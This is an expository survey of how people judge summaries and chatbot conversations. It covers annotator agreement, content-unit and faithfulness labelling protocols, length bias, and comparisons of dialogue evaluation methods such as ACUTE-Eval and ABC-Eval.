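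Researchers often treat the final SummEval scores as a standard for testing automatic measures, but the agreement of 0.71 doesn't show that three independent experts would agree this well, because the experts had seen one another's answers. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge the risk that scores would drift towards the first-round average, and say they encouraged the experts to remain critical. The choice of cases to review also had a large effect on the statistic, since alpha usually squares the gaps between ratings and the second round focused on gaps of three and four points. Some of these gaps were surely mistakes that a second look ought to correct, but the best estimate of how well such experts agree when they work alone is still 0.41.

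The crowd workers had agreed slightly better than that, but their average scores for individual summaries had almost no correlation with the experts'. Three example summaries from Fabbri and colleagues, all of a story about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, suggest why. Each cell gives the experts' average first and the crowd's second.

| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
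|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and accurate | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
| Unclear pronouns, factual errors | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
| Accurate, but repeats words and phrases | 3.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.2 |

The experts gave the third summary full marks for consistency and very low marks for fluency, but the crowd's four scores for it were within half a point of each other. Fabbri and colleagues found this pattern throughout the crowd's ratings and suggest that workers let one overall impression of a summary affect all four answers. The crowd workers also scored the summary with factual errors higher for relevance than the accurate one.

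The near-zero correlation is for single summaries, so it doesn't show whether crowd workers and experts would have ranked the systems differently. Fabbri and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Owczarzak and colleagues, which found that inconsistent annotation changed the ranking of single summaries but barely changed the ranking of systems. That finding is not reassuring if the crowd workers and the experts were judging different things.

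### The same criteria in eight languages

Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, had even more trouble with SummEval's criteria. They were collecting ratings of news summaries in Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Japanese, Spanish, Turkish, Ukrainian and Yoruba. In earlier experiments with the four criteria, agreement was close to zero, and annotators seemed to struggle to tell the criteria apart. The researchers therefore kept only two, coherence (how grammatical and readable a summary is) and completeness (how well it captures the main ideas). Three people rated each summary from 1 to 4.

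With two criteria, alpha averaged 0.40 for coherence and 0.47 for completeness across languages. Hebrew had the highest figures (0.71 and 0.65), and Arabic had some of the lowest (0.32 and 0.35).

Fewer criteria may not be the main reason for the improvement. The summaries came from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and their scores in an earlier round of data collection were too similar to be useful. Mondshine and colleagues therefore deliberately damaged a third of the summaries, for example by putting sentences in the wrong order. The added variety raises alpha, so the figures of 0.40 and 0.47 are probably higher than annotators would reach on the models' real output. Newer models write more consistently good summaries, so their scores should be even more similar.

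It is also unclear what the second criterion, completeness, measured. To lower it, the researchers replaced names in the summary with others from the article and inserted an unrelated sentence. These changes make a summary inaccurate or irrelevant, but they mostly don't remove its main ideas. The paper's list of limitations even calls the criterion "consistency". The researchers' definition of coherence also includes what SummEval calls fluency. Merging criteria spares annotators distinctions they find difficult, but developers can then no longer tell from a low score what to fix.

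### Smaller units and a single reference

In 2019 Ori Shapira and colleagues introduced LitePyramid, a version of the Pyramid method meant to be cheaper and simple enough for crowd workers. Each unit is a sentence that states one brief fact, and annotators no longer have to match units across references and weight them.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, used even smaller units, called atomic content units, and took them from a single reference. For each sentence of the reference, they wrote one unit for the main statement and one for each further fact, repeating only as much context as the fact needed. "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to repair the bridge" would become "The council voted to repair the bridge", "The vote was 7 to 4" and "The vote was on Tuesday". Crowd workers who had passed a test then read a system's summary and marked whether it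 contained each unit.

The score is the share of units that the summary contains. Because the units have no weights, a summary that gives the result and the day of the vote scores 2/3, the same as one that gives the day and the count but not the result. The Pyramid method would probably score the first summary higher, because most reference writers would mention the result.

A long summary has more room for units, so Liu and colleagues also calculate a normalised score that penalises summaries longer than the reference:

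normalised score = share of units × e^((1 − L)/c),

where L is the summary's length divided by the reference's, and c sets the strength of the penalty. (There is no penalty if L is 1 or less.) If c were 2, a summary half as long again as the reference would keep e^(−0.25), or 78%, of its score. The researchers chose c so that scores no longer depended on length.

The penalty changes the ranking considerably. On news articles, the GLOBAL system's summaries contained the fewest units of the 12 systems (36.4%) but were also the shortest, averaging 55.5 words. After normalisation, GLOBAL came fifth. GSum, which averaged 77.6 words, fell from second place to fourth. Readers differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter summaries, and Liu and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality.

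The RoSE collection, built with this protocol, has about 22,000 scored summaries from 28 systems, covering news articles and chat conversations. Crowd workers gave the yes/no answers, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75, above the usual lower threshold of 0.667. The crowd workers in SummEval had an alpha of 0.49.

But alpha covers only the second step. Liu and colleagues wrote all the units themselves, and they accept that other people would have written different ones. They argue that this can't favour any system because every system is scored on the same units. However, a consistent habit in how they wrote the units could still favour some systems. If they tended to split figures and dates into separate units but kept explanations whole, a system that reports many figures would gain on every article.

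The number of articles judged may matter as much as the protocol. Liu and colleagues estimated statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real difference. For two systems whose word overlap with the references differs by one or two percentage points, power was about 20% with 100 articles and about 50% with 500. Studies at the time typically used 50 to 100 articles, so a finding of no significant difference between two similar systems was weak evidence that they were equally good.

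### Four protocols on the same summaries

Liu and colleagues tested how the choice of protocol affects the result by having the same pool of crowd workers judge 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles in three further ways, each on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first, annotators rated how much they liked a summary without seeing the article. In the second, they saw the article and rated how well the summary covered its important information. In the third, they rated how similar the summary's content was to that of the reference summary.

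| Protocol | Compared with | Alpha | Correlation with summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior preference | Nothing | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Reference-free rating | The article | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Reference-based rating | The reference | 0.27 | −0.55 |
| Content units (normalised) | Units from the reference | 0.75 | −0.30 |

The alpha for content units comes from the whole RoSE collection. Annotators agreed much more on content units than on the reference-based rating, even though both protocols compare a summary with the same reference, so most of the gain seems to come from replacing one broad question with many narrow ones. The two protocols produced fairly similar system rankings, with a correlation of 0.76 between their average scores.

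Reference-free ratings, by contrast, had a correlation of −0.09 with the content units and −0.25 with the reference-based ratings. With only 12 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the minus signs mean little. Still, two protocols meant to measure whether a summary has the right content showed no sign of agreeing.

The reference-free ratings did correlate strongly with prior preference (0.93), even though the annotators giving reference-free ratings had the article and those giving prior preferences didn't. Liu and colleagues conclude that annotators' general taste in summaries may be deciding their answers about content. In a small check on four annotators, each person's reference-free scores had a correlation of 0.40 with their own prior preferences, but only 0.19 with the other annotators' reference-free scores.

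The high correlation could also partly reflect quality that both protocols detect. A clear, informative summary often looks that way even to someone who hasn't read the article, and longer summaries do cover more. But if annotators had used the article carefully, they should have marked some systems down for leaving out its main point, an omission that can't be detected from the summary alone, and the two sets of scores should have differed more than they did.

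The researchers then compared a 2022 version of the language model GPT-3, which had not been trained on this task, with three other systems and the references.

| Summary by | Prior preference | Reference-free | Reference-based | Content units | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% | 66.4 |
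| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 30% | 61.6 |
| A person (the reference) | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – | 54.9 |

GPT-3 ranked first under both protocols that don't use the reference summary and last under both that do. Length can't explain why annotators preferred GPT-3 to BART, since the two models' summaries were equally long. Unlike GPT-3, BART and BRIO had learned what this dataset's summaries usually contain from thousands of its reference summaries.

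### Likeness to a reference or readers' preferences?

Liu and colleagues favour judging summaries against a reference. They argue that a summary should meet a stated requirement, and that a free rating lets annotators replace that requirement with their own taste. They see a particular danger with language models trained on human preferences, which could learn to write what annotators generally like and then score well whether or not they pick out the right content.

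This argument depends on the reference being a good statement of what the summary should contain, which it often isn't for the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Their references are bullet points from the newspapers' websites, joined into a paragraph, and some include links or teasers for other stories. When Fabbri and colleagues had experts rate these references alongside the systems' summaries, the references averaged 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance. Summaries that copied the first three sentences of each article averaged 4.16 and 4.14. Annotators who disliked the references in Liu and colleagues' experiment may have had good reasons, and a system can lose content units by leaving out something that didn't belong in the summary. Liu and colleagues concede that a dataset's references may not be a true gold standard, and that the Pyramid method had a reason for using several of them.

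Meeting summaries show a similar conflict. *Policies and Evaluation for Online Meeting Summarization* (Schneider, Turchi and Waibel, 2025) tested systems that summarise a meeting while it is still going on. Two of them scored almost the same on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human reference summaries, at 42.7 and 42.6. But two annotators who rated the summaries from 1 to 5 gave the first system an average of 3.6, the lowest of the six they judged, and the second 4.4. Counting shared words is much cruder than checking content units, and the test set had only 12 meetings. However, in an earlier contest on the same kind of material, annotators had rated several systems' summaries above the human references, so closeness to those references was a doubtful goal.

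High agreement on content units shows only that annotators can tell whether a fact is present, which is much easier than judging whether it belongs in the summary. The reference-free ratings in Liu and colleagues' study had low agreement, but they had more statistical power than either reference-based protocol, so they were better at distinguishing between systems. However, they may have been distinguishing them by summary length.

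Anyone testing an automatic measure against human scores has to choose between reference-based and reference-free ratings, often without noticing. Across the 12 systems, ROUGE had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the reference-based ratings and −0.21 with the reference-free ones. An LLM judge based on GPT-4 had done well against the scores in SummEval, but its correlation with content-unit scores on single summaries was only 0.27, compared with 0.47 for ROUGE. Today's judges are far more capable, but no judge can fully match two sets of human ratings that rank the systems differently.

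The two standards haven't always conflicted. At DUC in 2005, assessors judged responsiveness without a reference, and Dang found a rank correlation of 0.90 between their average scores for automatic systems and a version of ROUGE that used four to nine references per topic. The systems there differed more in quality, which makes any two rankings agree better. DUC had also removed several causes of the later conflict. All summaries had the same 250-word limit, so none could score higher by being longer. The references were careful answers to the same question the systems were given. The assessors had also written summaries on the topic themselves, so they knew what the articles contained, whereas a crowd worker rating a dozen summaries of a news story may barely have read the story.

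## How do annotators decide whether a summary is faithful to its source?

To judge faithfulness, annotators check whether the source supports the claims in a summary. They don't have to decide which facts the summary should include. Even on this narrower question, experts disagree often enough that several recent test collections have a separate label for doubtful cases.

Suppose an article reads: "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to repair the old bridge. Engineers found rust in its cables in May. The bridge, which 9,000 drivers cross every day, will close in March for about a year. Ana Ruiz, who voted against the plan, wanted to spend the money on schools." A system summarises it as "The council voted unanimously to repair the bridge, which opened in 1932. Commuters face a year of delays."

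"Unanimously" contradicts the source, because four councillors voted against the repairs. The opening date is unsupported, because the article neither confirms it nor rules it out. The delays are a borderline inference, because the article never mentions them but closing such a busy bridge will probably cause some. One annotator may accept this as obvious, while another may object that there could be a second bridge nearby.

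Studies ask about faithfulness in four main ways. The table shows how these two annotators would answer each one.

| Form of the question | Accepts the inference | Rejects the inference |
|---|---|---|
| One label for the summary | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| One label per sentence | Only the first is unfaithful | Both are unfaithful |
| Marked spans | "unanimously", "which opened in 1932" | The same, and "a year of delays" |
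| Separate claims | 3 of 5 supported | 1 of 5 supported |

For the last row, someone first splits the summary into five claims: the council voted for repairs, the vote was unanimous, the bridge opened in 1932, commuters face delays, and the delays will last a year. The annotators disagree on the more detailed questions, but agree perfectly when they give one label for the whole summary, only because one clear error is enough to fail it.

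### Marking errors in news summaries

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries from four systems and the introductory sentence that a journalist had written. Three trained annotators highlighted any text that the article didn't support, which the researchers called a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information from the article, and an extrinsic one adds information that isn't there. Intrinsic hallucinations can include claims that the article neither contradicts nor confirms, such as one summary's description of a politician as a "former London mayoral candidate".

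Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of summaries contained a hallucination. So did 77% of the journalists' sentences, because an introduction often gives facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. These figures are conservative, since a summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

Annotators' agreement on whether each word was faithful or part of an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination was between 0.67 and 0.73 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. This doesn't measure how often they found the same error, because each word counted separately and marked spans averaged six to eight words. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) notes that annotators often marked the entire summary when it missed the article's meaning.

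In a second task, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the hallucinated summaries were true. For the best system, all three annotators called about 11% of them true. Kappa was higher on this task, at 0.88 to 0.91.

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had annotators judge summaries one sentence at a time, after a pilot study found lower agreement when annotators rated whole summaries. Three crowd workers who had passed a test judged each of 4,942 sentences from nine systems, and assigned one or more error types to each sentence they considered unfaithful.

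| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Relation | The council refused to repair the bridge. |
| Entity | The council voted to repair the school. |
| Circumstance | The council voted on Thursday. |
| Coreference | The council voted for repairs. She preferred schools. (Nobody in the summary is "she".) |
| Link between statements | After the council voted, engineers found rust. |
| Out of article | The bridge opened in 1932. |
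| Grammar | The bridge voted repair have closed. |

Pagnoni and colleagues had three annotators judge whether each summary sentence was faithful, and report a kappa of 0.58. They also report that, on average, 91% of annotators sided with the majority, but with three annotators and two labels this figure can't fall below 67%. An average of 91% means that all three agreed on about 73% of sentences.

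When all three annotators agreed that a sentence was unfaithful, kappa for the error type was only 0.39. The types can overlap. If the article doesn't mention a mayor, "The mayor voted against the repairs" could be labelled an entity error, because it names the wrong person, or an out-of-article error. The crowd's majority label matched an expert's much better, with a kappa of 0.86 on 201 sentences. This supports using the majority label, but it doesn't show that a single worker's label is as reliable.

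### Rating, ranking and judging clause by clause

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) also used crowd workers to compare ratings with best-worst scaling, in which annotators pick only the most and least faithful of four summaries. The researchers used 100 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and 100 from the BBC, with summaries from four systems. Alpha measures agreement on single summaries. To check the system scores, they split the annotations into two halves and calculated the correlation between them.

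| Protocol | CNN/*Daily Mail*: alpha | Correlation of halves | BBC: alpha | Correlation of halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst, with size of difference | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Ranking helped most on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, where annotators rated most summaries 4 or 5 and the systems' averages were all between 3.86 and 4.02. Such similar ratings keep alpha low. On the BBC articles, the systems differed more, and ratings worked about as well as ranking. The correlations are based on only four systems, so small differences between the correlations mean little. Best-worst scaling, like any method that only compares summaries, can't show how many of them contain errors.

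Tang and colleagues also asked 43 workers to repeat their annotations a week later. On the five-point scale, their ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points. Some of the disagreement between workers therefore comes from individual workers rating inconsistently.

Long summaries make it harder to give one overall judgement. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) found 44 papers in which people had judged summaries from datasets with an average summary length of at least 150 words. Annotators judged the whole summary at once in 37 of them, and only 12 of the 44 reported agreement between annotators.

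The researchers then compared this practice with clause-by-clause judgement on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Three annotators answered yes or no for each clause, and the summary's score was the share of clauses that the source supported. The standard deviation between annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale, fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the papers. It fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3, when the researchers stopped the systems from copying long phrases out of the papers. The systems' ranking stayed the same.

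Part of this improvement comes from how the scores are calculated. If two annotators each reject two of a summary's 20 clauses, both give it 90, even if they rejected entirely different clauses. For the stories, the overall scores also came from different people, in an earlier study. Another experiment by Krishna and colleagues is a better test of clause judgements. Annotators checked 100 clauses, half of them with planted errors, and were right 93% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71.

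Judging every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues also tested having each annotator judge only a random half. These scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was between 0.78 and 0.89), but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%.

Judging only part of a summary is riskier when errors are rare. If a summary has one false clause and three annotators each judge their own random half of the clauses, there is a one in eight chance that none of them sees it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged this limit but thought it didn't matter for the systems of the time, which made many errors.

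### Disputed labels in recent collections

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced two labels for the grey area between faithful and unfaithful. A "benign" hallucination is not supported by the source, but world knowledge or common sense backs it up and a reader would accept it. A "questionable" one is likely to divide opinion. Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked 660 summaries by ten language models. The researchers chose passages because automatic detectors disagreed on them, so annotators should agree less than they would on ordinary summaries.

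When annotators worked alone in the first round, their agreement (alpha) was sometimes as low as 0, but it rose considerably after they discussed their disagreements. The reported alpha is 0.75 for distinguishing clearly faithful from clearly unfaithful summaries, and 0.58 when benign cases count as faithful and questionable ones form a third group.

Counting benign and questionable hallucinations as errors can change the ranking of systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of ten when only clear, unwanted hallucinations counted against it (49% of its summaries), but tied for seventh when benign and questionable ones counted too (84%). *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) also reports some wrong annotations in the collection.

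Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, had professional linguists look for ambiguity in 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and two experts made the final decision. They found 131 sentences (17%) that a reader could correctly interpret as either faithful or unfaithful. Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous was fairly good, with a kappa of about 0.73.

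Older collections that researchers still use to test automatic judges also contain wrong and ambiguous labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) took 1,749 claims from 14 such collections, some of them made from summaries, used language models to find labels that might be wrong, and then examined 344 by hand. Of all 1,749 labels, 117 (6.7%) were wrong and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The true shares may be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the models hadn't challenged.

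After Seo and colleagues corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous cases, MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, fell from second place to fifth among nine models. In one set of news summaries, the number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21.

With newer models, doubtful sentences can outnumber clear errors. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and other models. They used the label "out-dependent" for sentences that follow from the source only when combined with outside knowledge. About 74% of all sentences were faithful, 15% were unfaithful and 9% were out-dependent. For GPT-5, only 6% were unfaithful, but 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. A study with just two labels would have to count each of those doubtful sentences as faithful or unfaithful, and the choice could more than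 triple GPT-5's error rate.

Experts can still agree closely on some material. In *LongNovel* (2026), which covers summaries of novels, two researchers reached a kappa of 0.82 on errors of time and 1.00 on several other types, including wrong numbers and invented events. These errors are probably easier to recognise than doubtful inferences.

### Why annotators disagree

Differences in world knowledge are one cause of disagreement between annotators. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963, and the summary describes this as a win at the Masters Tournament. An annotator who knows that the winner receives a green jacket may not notice that the article doesn't explain this, while another sees an unsupported claim.

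Ding and colleagues have annotators search the web and cite a page before using the out-dependent label, so that they don't have to decide what counts as common knowledge. A citation doesn't determine whether the addition is acceptable. Maynez and colleagues favour allowing true additions that improve a summary, while Koupaee and colleagues require the source to support everything.

Annotators also differ on how far a summary may go beyond the source's wording. Koupaee and colleagues cite an article in which parents rescue a boy from a pit. The summary says that they "jumped in" to save him, but they could have used a rope. Another of their examples refers to "US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This summary is faithful if it means that Trump commented on climate change and lists Brexit as a separate topic, but unfaithful if it means that he commented on both.

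Other disagreements occur because an annotator misses an error. This is more likely with long sources, because annotators have to search thousands of words before they can say that something isn't there. In Krishna and colleagues' test, automatically highlighting relevant passages improved neither accuracy (92%, against 93% without it) nor agreement. Nearly all their annotators said that they still had to read the whole document.

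Annotators who give one label to a whole summary may also be too lenient. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators apply this rule. They had five language models score each summary sentence in four collections, then compared the existing labels with each summary's lowest sentence score, which follows the strict rule, and its average score, which gives credit for mostly correct summaries. The average correlated better with the labels for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

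The evidence about people is weaker than this suggests. HaluEval is one of the two collections with the clearest pattern, but Ding and colleagues list its annotator as ChatGPT. Noisy sentence judgements also hurt the strict score more than they hurt the average, although Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand and found the models accurate enough for their test.

Their review of individual sentences is more direct evidence. It covered summaries labelled faithful in which all five models had flagged the same problem sentence or sentences. Outside HaluEval, a human reviewer confirmed that 37 of 51 flagged sentences were unfaithful.

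Annotators could produce this pattern without being lenient. If they notice each false sentence 60% of the time, a summary with one false sentence passes 40% of the time, but one with three passes only about 6% of the time. Their labels would then follow the average even though they reject every summary in which they see an error. Clearer instructions might correct leniency, but they won't help annotators who overlook errors.

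Finally, rare errors depress kappa, and this will matter more as models improve.

### Do smaller units remove disagreement?

Judging a summary in smaller units should help most by reducing missed errors, because annotators have to judge every clause. Annotators also don't have to decide how much a single error should lower a long summary's score.

Showing annotators single claims beside the relevant evidence doesn't settle whether an inference is acceptable. In *LOOMSUM* (2026), three annotators rated claims this way, using summaries of long documents with tables. Depending on the criterion, all three gave the same rating 69% to 75% of the time. Their ratings were within one point of each other 75% to 81% of the time, so most disagreements were by two points or more.

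Splitting a claim can even increase the effect of a disagreement on the scores. The two annotators of the bridge summary gave it 3/5 and 1/5, a gap of 40 percentage points. If "Commuters face a year of delays" had stayed as one claim, the same opinions would have produced scores of 2/4 and 1/4, a gap of 25 points.

The score also depends on how much context each claim keeps. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 0 as a single claim, but 2/3 if the population, the year and the exclusion count as separate claims. However, "France has a population of 64.5 million" may be wrong when it is separated from the exclusion.

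Their software therefore checks the main statement and its qualifications together, but scores them separately. On 157 biographies, its scores matched human scores more closely than scores given to whole claims did. However, the human scores were also calculated as shares of small facts, so the comparison favours a method that counts small units.

In many studies, a researcher or a program splits each summary into claims once, and all the annotators judge the same list. As with content units, their agreement doesn't reflect differences in how people would split the summary. To measure the effect of those differences, two people would have to split the same summaries independently and the same annotators judge both lists.

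## How are conversations with a dialogue system judged?

Annotators can check a summary against its source article, but a casual conversation has no source text that determines what a system should reply. If a user writes, "The bridge I take to work is closing in March", the system could reply well by sympathising, asking about other routes or mentioning a ferry. Similarity to a reference reply is therefore a poor guide to quality. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of −0.88 between chatbots' BLEU scores, which count words shared with reference replies, and the ratings of people who had talked to them.

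Researchers can give every translation system the same sentence, but two dialogue systems soon have to answer different messages, because a user's second message depends on the system's first reply. One system may also get a talkative user and the other someone who only types "ok". Researchers can avoid this by giving all systems the same unfinished conversation and having annotators judge only the next reply, but then the annotators can't see whether a system would repeat or contradict itself later.

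Either the person who had the conversation or an outside reader can judge it. The participant knows what they wanted from the conversation and whether they enjoyed it, which an outsider has to guess from the transcript. But several outsiders can judge the same conversation, so researchers can measure how well they agree.

If a system has a definite task, such as booking a flight, researchers can check whether it succeeded, but open-ended chat has no such test. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020) notes that people may talk to a system often or at length out of habit rather than because it is good, and that repeatedly asking them for ratings interrupts the conversation.

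### Judging replies and whole conversations

Most protocols fit into a table with four cells:

| | After each reply | After the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **One system** | Label or rate the reply | Rate the conversation, usually from 1 to 5 |
| **Two systems** | Choose between two possible replies | Choose between two conversations |

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which presented Google's chatbot Meena, introduced a widely used pair of yes/no labels for single replies. Crowd workers judge first whether a reply is sensible, meaning completely reasonable in context, and then whether it is specific to that context. "That's a shame" is a sensible reply to the message about the bridge, but it isn't specific, because it would suit almost any bad news. Without the second label, a chatbot could score well by giving only bland replies.

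The overall score is the average of the two percentages. A chatbot that gives sensible replies 80% of the time and specific replies 60% of the time scores 70, but so does one that is sensible 95% of the time and specific 45% of the time, which would be safer and duller to talk to.

Google collected these labels in two ways, according to *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022). Workers either judged replies to excerpts of two or three turns, or chatted with the system themselves, starting from a greeting with no set topic. Scores from different studies are hard to compare even when the labels have the same names. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) asked the questions in another language about a chatbot with a fixed role. It couldn't reuse Google's score for human conversation, so it transcribed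 100 phone calls between people and had five outside workers label each turn.

To compare whole conversations, many researchers have used ACUTE-Eval, which Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, designed as follows:

1. Researchers collect conversations between people and each of two chatbots.
2. An annotator who took part in none of them sees one conversation from each chatbot, side by side. The chatbots' lines are in colour and the people's are in grey, because only the chatbots are under judgement.
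3. The annotator answers one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", by choosing one of the chatbots, and is encouraged to give a short reason.
4. Researchers discard annotators who never give a reason or who fail a test pair, in which a person should clearly beat a weak chatbot.
5. They count each chatbot's wins and test whether the difference could be due to chance.

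Li and colleagues chose the questions by trying out 13 wordings and keeping those on which annotators agreed most. For interestingness, 86.7% of annotators gave the same answer when told that one speaker was interesting and one boring and asked which was more interesting, compared with 69.6% when asked who was "more boring to talk to". But they tested each wording on a single pair of conversations with about 20 annotations, so a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

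They also tried a cheaper version called self-chat, in which each chatbot talks to itself and people judge only the transcripts. It gave the same ranking as conversations with people, except that a model from Hugging Face fell from fourth of seven to last because its conversations with itself soon degenerated. That model won 55% of comparisons against a simple baseline when people talked to both, but only 26% with self-chat. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) used self-chat for some early design choices for BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, and conversations with people for the final evaluation.

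Li and colleagues present ACUTE-Eval as more sensitive than ratings from 1 to 5, meaning that it detects more significant differences between systems, but their results are mixed. Of nine pairs of chatbots with published engagingness ratings, five differed significantly in the ratings, three in ACUTE-Eval with human conversations, and all nine in ACUTE-Eval with self-chat.

### Which protocol detects a difference?

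*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five protocols on pairs of chatbots that differed in one known respect. Each pair consisted of BlenderBot3B, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and one of three variants: the same model without a minimum reply length, a smaller version with 90 million parameters, or a version without the final training on conversations.

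In two of the protocols, annotators compared whole conversations, as in ACUTE-Eval. One used chatbots' conversations with people, and the other used self-chat. In the other three, crowd workers judged conversations while having them. Each conversation began with "Hi!" and ended after the worker and the chatbot had each taken six turns.

In the pairwise protocol, the worker saw two possible replies after every message, one from each chatbot, and chose the better one, which became part of the conversation. Both chatbots therefore answered the same message, but after a few turns each was continuing a conversation that the other had partly written. Public leaderboards also rank chatbots by users' votes.

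In the other two protocols, the worker talked to one chatbot, labelled each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting where that applied, and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end.

The table shows BlenderBot3B's win rates on the question of which chatbot the worker would prefer for a long conversation. For the protocols that rate one chatbot at a time, Smith and colleagues calculated these rates by repeatedly sampling each chatbot's scores and comparing the samples.

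| BlenderBot3B's rival | Choice per reply | Choice per conversation | Choice, self-chat | Labels per reply | Rating per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| No conversational training | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

No protocol was best for all three pairs. Smith and colleagues suggest that a difference in length stands out when the two chatbots' replies are side by side, and that replies that make little sense, which were common without conversational training, are most obvious to someone taking part in the conversation.

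The figures for choices and labels per reply make these protocols look somewhat better than they are. Smith and colleagues left out the opening turns and counted each conversation as a win for the chatbot that did better on most of the rest, because this separated the chatbots more clearly. Against the model without conversational training, BlenderBot3B won 80% of single replies, which this calculation raised to 93%. That 80% is still higher than any other protocol's figure. In the reply length comparison, however, counting single replies lowers the win rate from 74% to 63%, clearly below the rate for choices between conversations.

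A higher win rate for BlenderBot3B is also better only if it really was the better chatbot. An earlier ACUTE-Eval test with self-chat had found no significant difference between it and the smaller model, so a protocol that rated them equal may have been right. The preference for longer replies could partly be a bias, like annotators' preference for longer summaries. But many workers mentioned information and detail when explaining their choices, so they may have liked what the extra words contained.

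When workers rated a whole conversation from 1 to 5, their ratings followed the later replies more closely than the earlier ones, which suggests that they remembered the end best. Average ratings also varied greatly with the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were online, so Smith and colleagues collected ratings for all four chatbots at the same time.

### Labelling particular behaviours

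Knowing that people prefer another chatbot isn't enough for a developer to work out what to fix. ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation) gives more detail. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), annotators gave each of the chatbot's replies 16 yes/no labels, including whether the chatbot contradicted itself, ignored what the user just said, repeated information, got a fact wrong, showed empathy or changed the topic.

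The test of ABC-Eval used 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, averaging 30 turns each. Outside crowd workers applied ABC-Eval's labels. They also judged the conversations in three other ways: rating each conversation from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, rating every reply on the same criteria, and choosing between pairs of conversations.

Annotators agreed more when they had fewer labels to keep in mind. In a first pilot, they worked with four to nine labels at once, and alpha was 0.18. After the researchers divided the work into tasks of one to four labels, alpha rose to 0.49. Some of the gain came from using more graduate annotators, but among graduates alone alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. In the full study, annotators also had to pass a test on practice conversations.

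Evaluators agreed more on most of the behaviour labels than on most of the ratings and choices. A follow-up study, *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023), reports the crowd workers' agreement for the two simpler protocols. Alpha ranged from 0.13 for grammaticality to 0.41 for informativeness when they rated whole conversations, and from 0.10 for engagingness to 0.51 for consistency when they chose between conversations.

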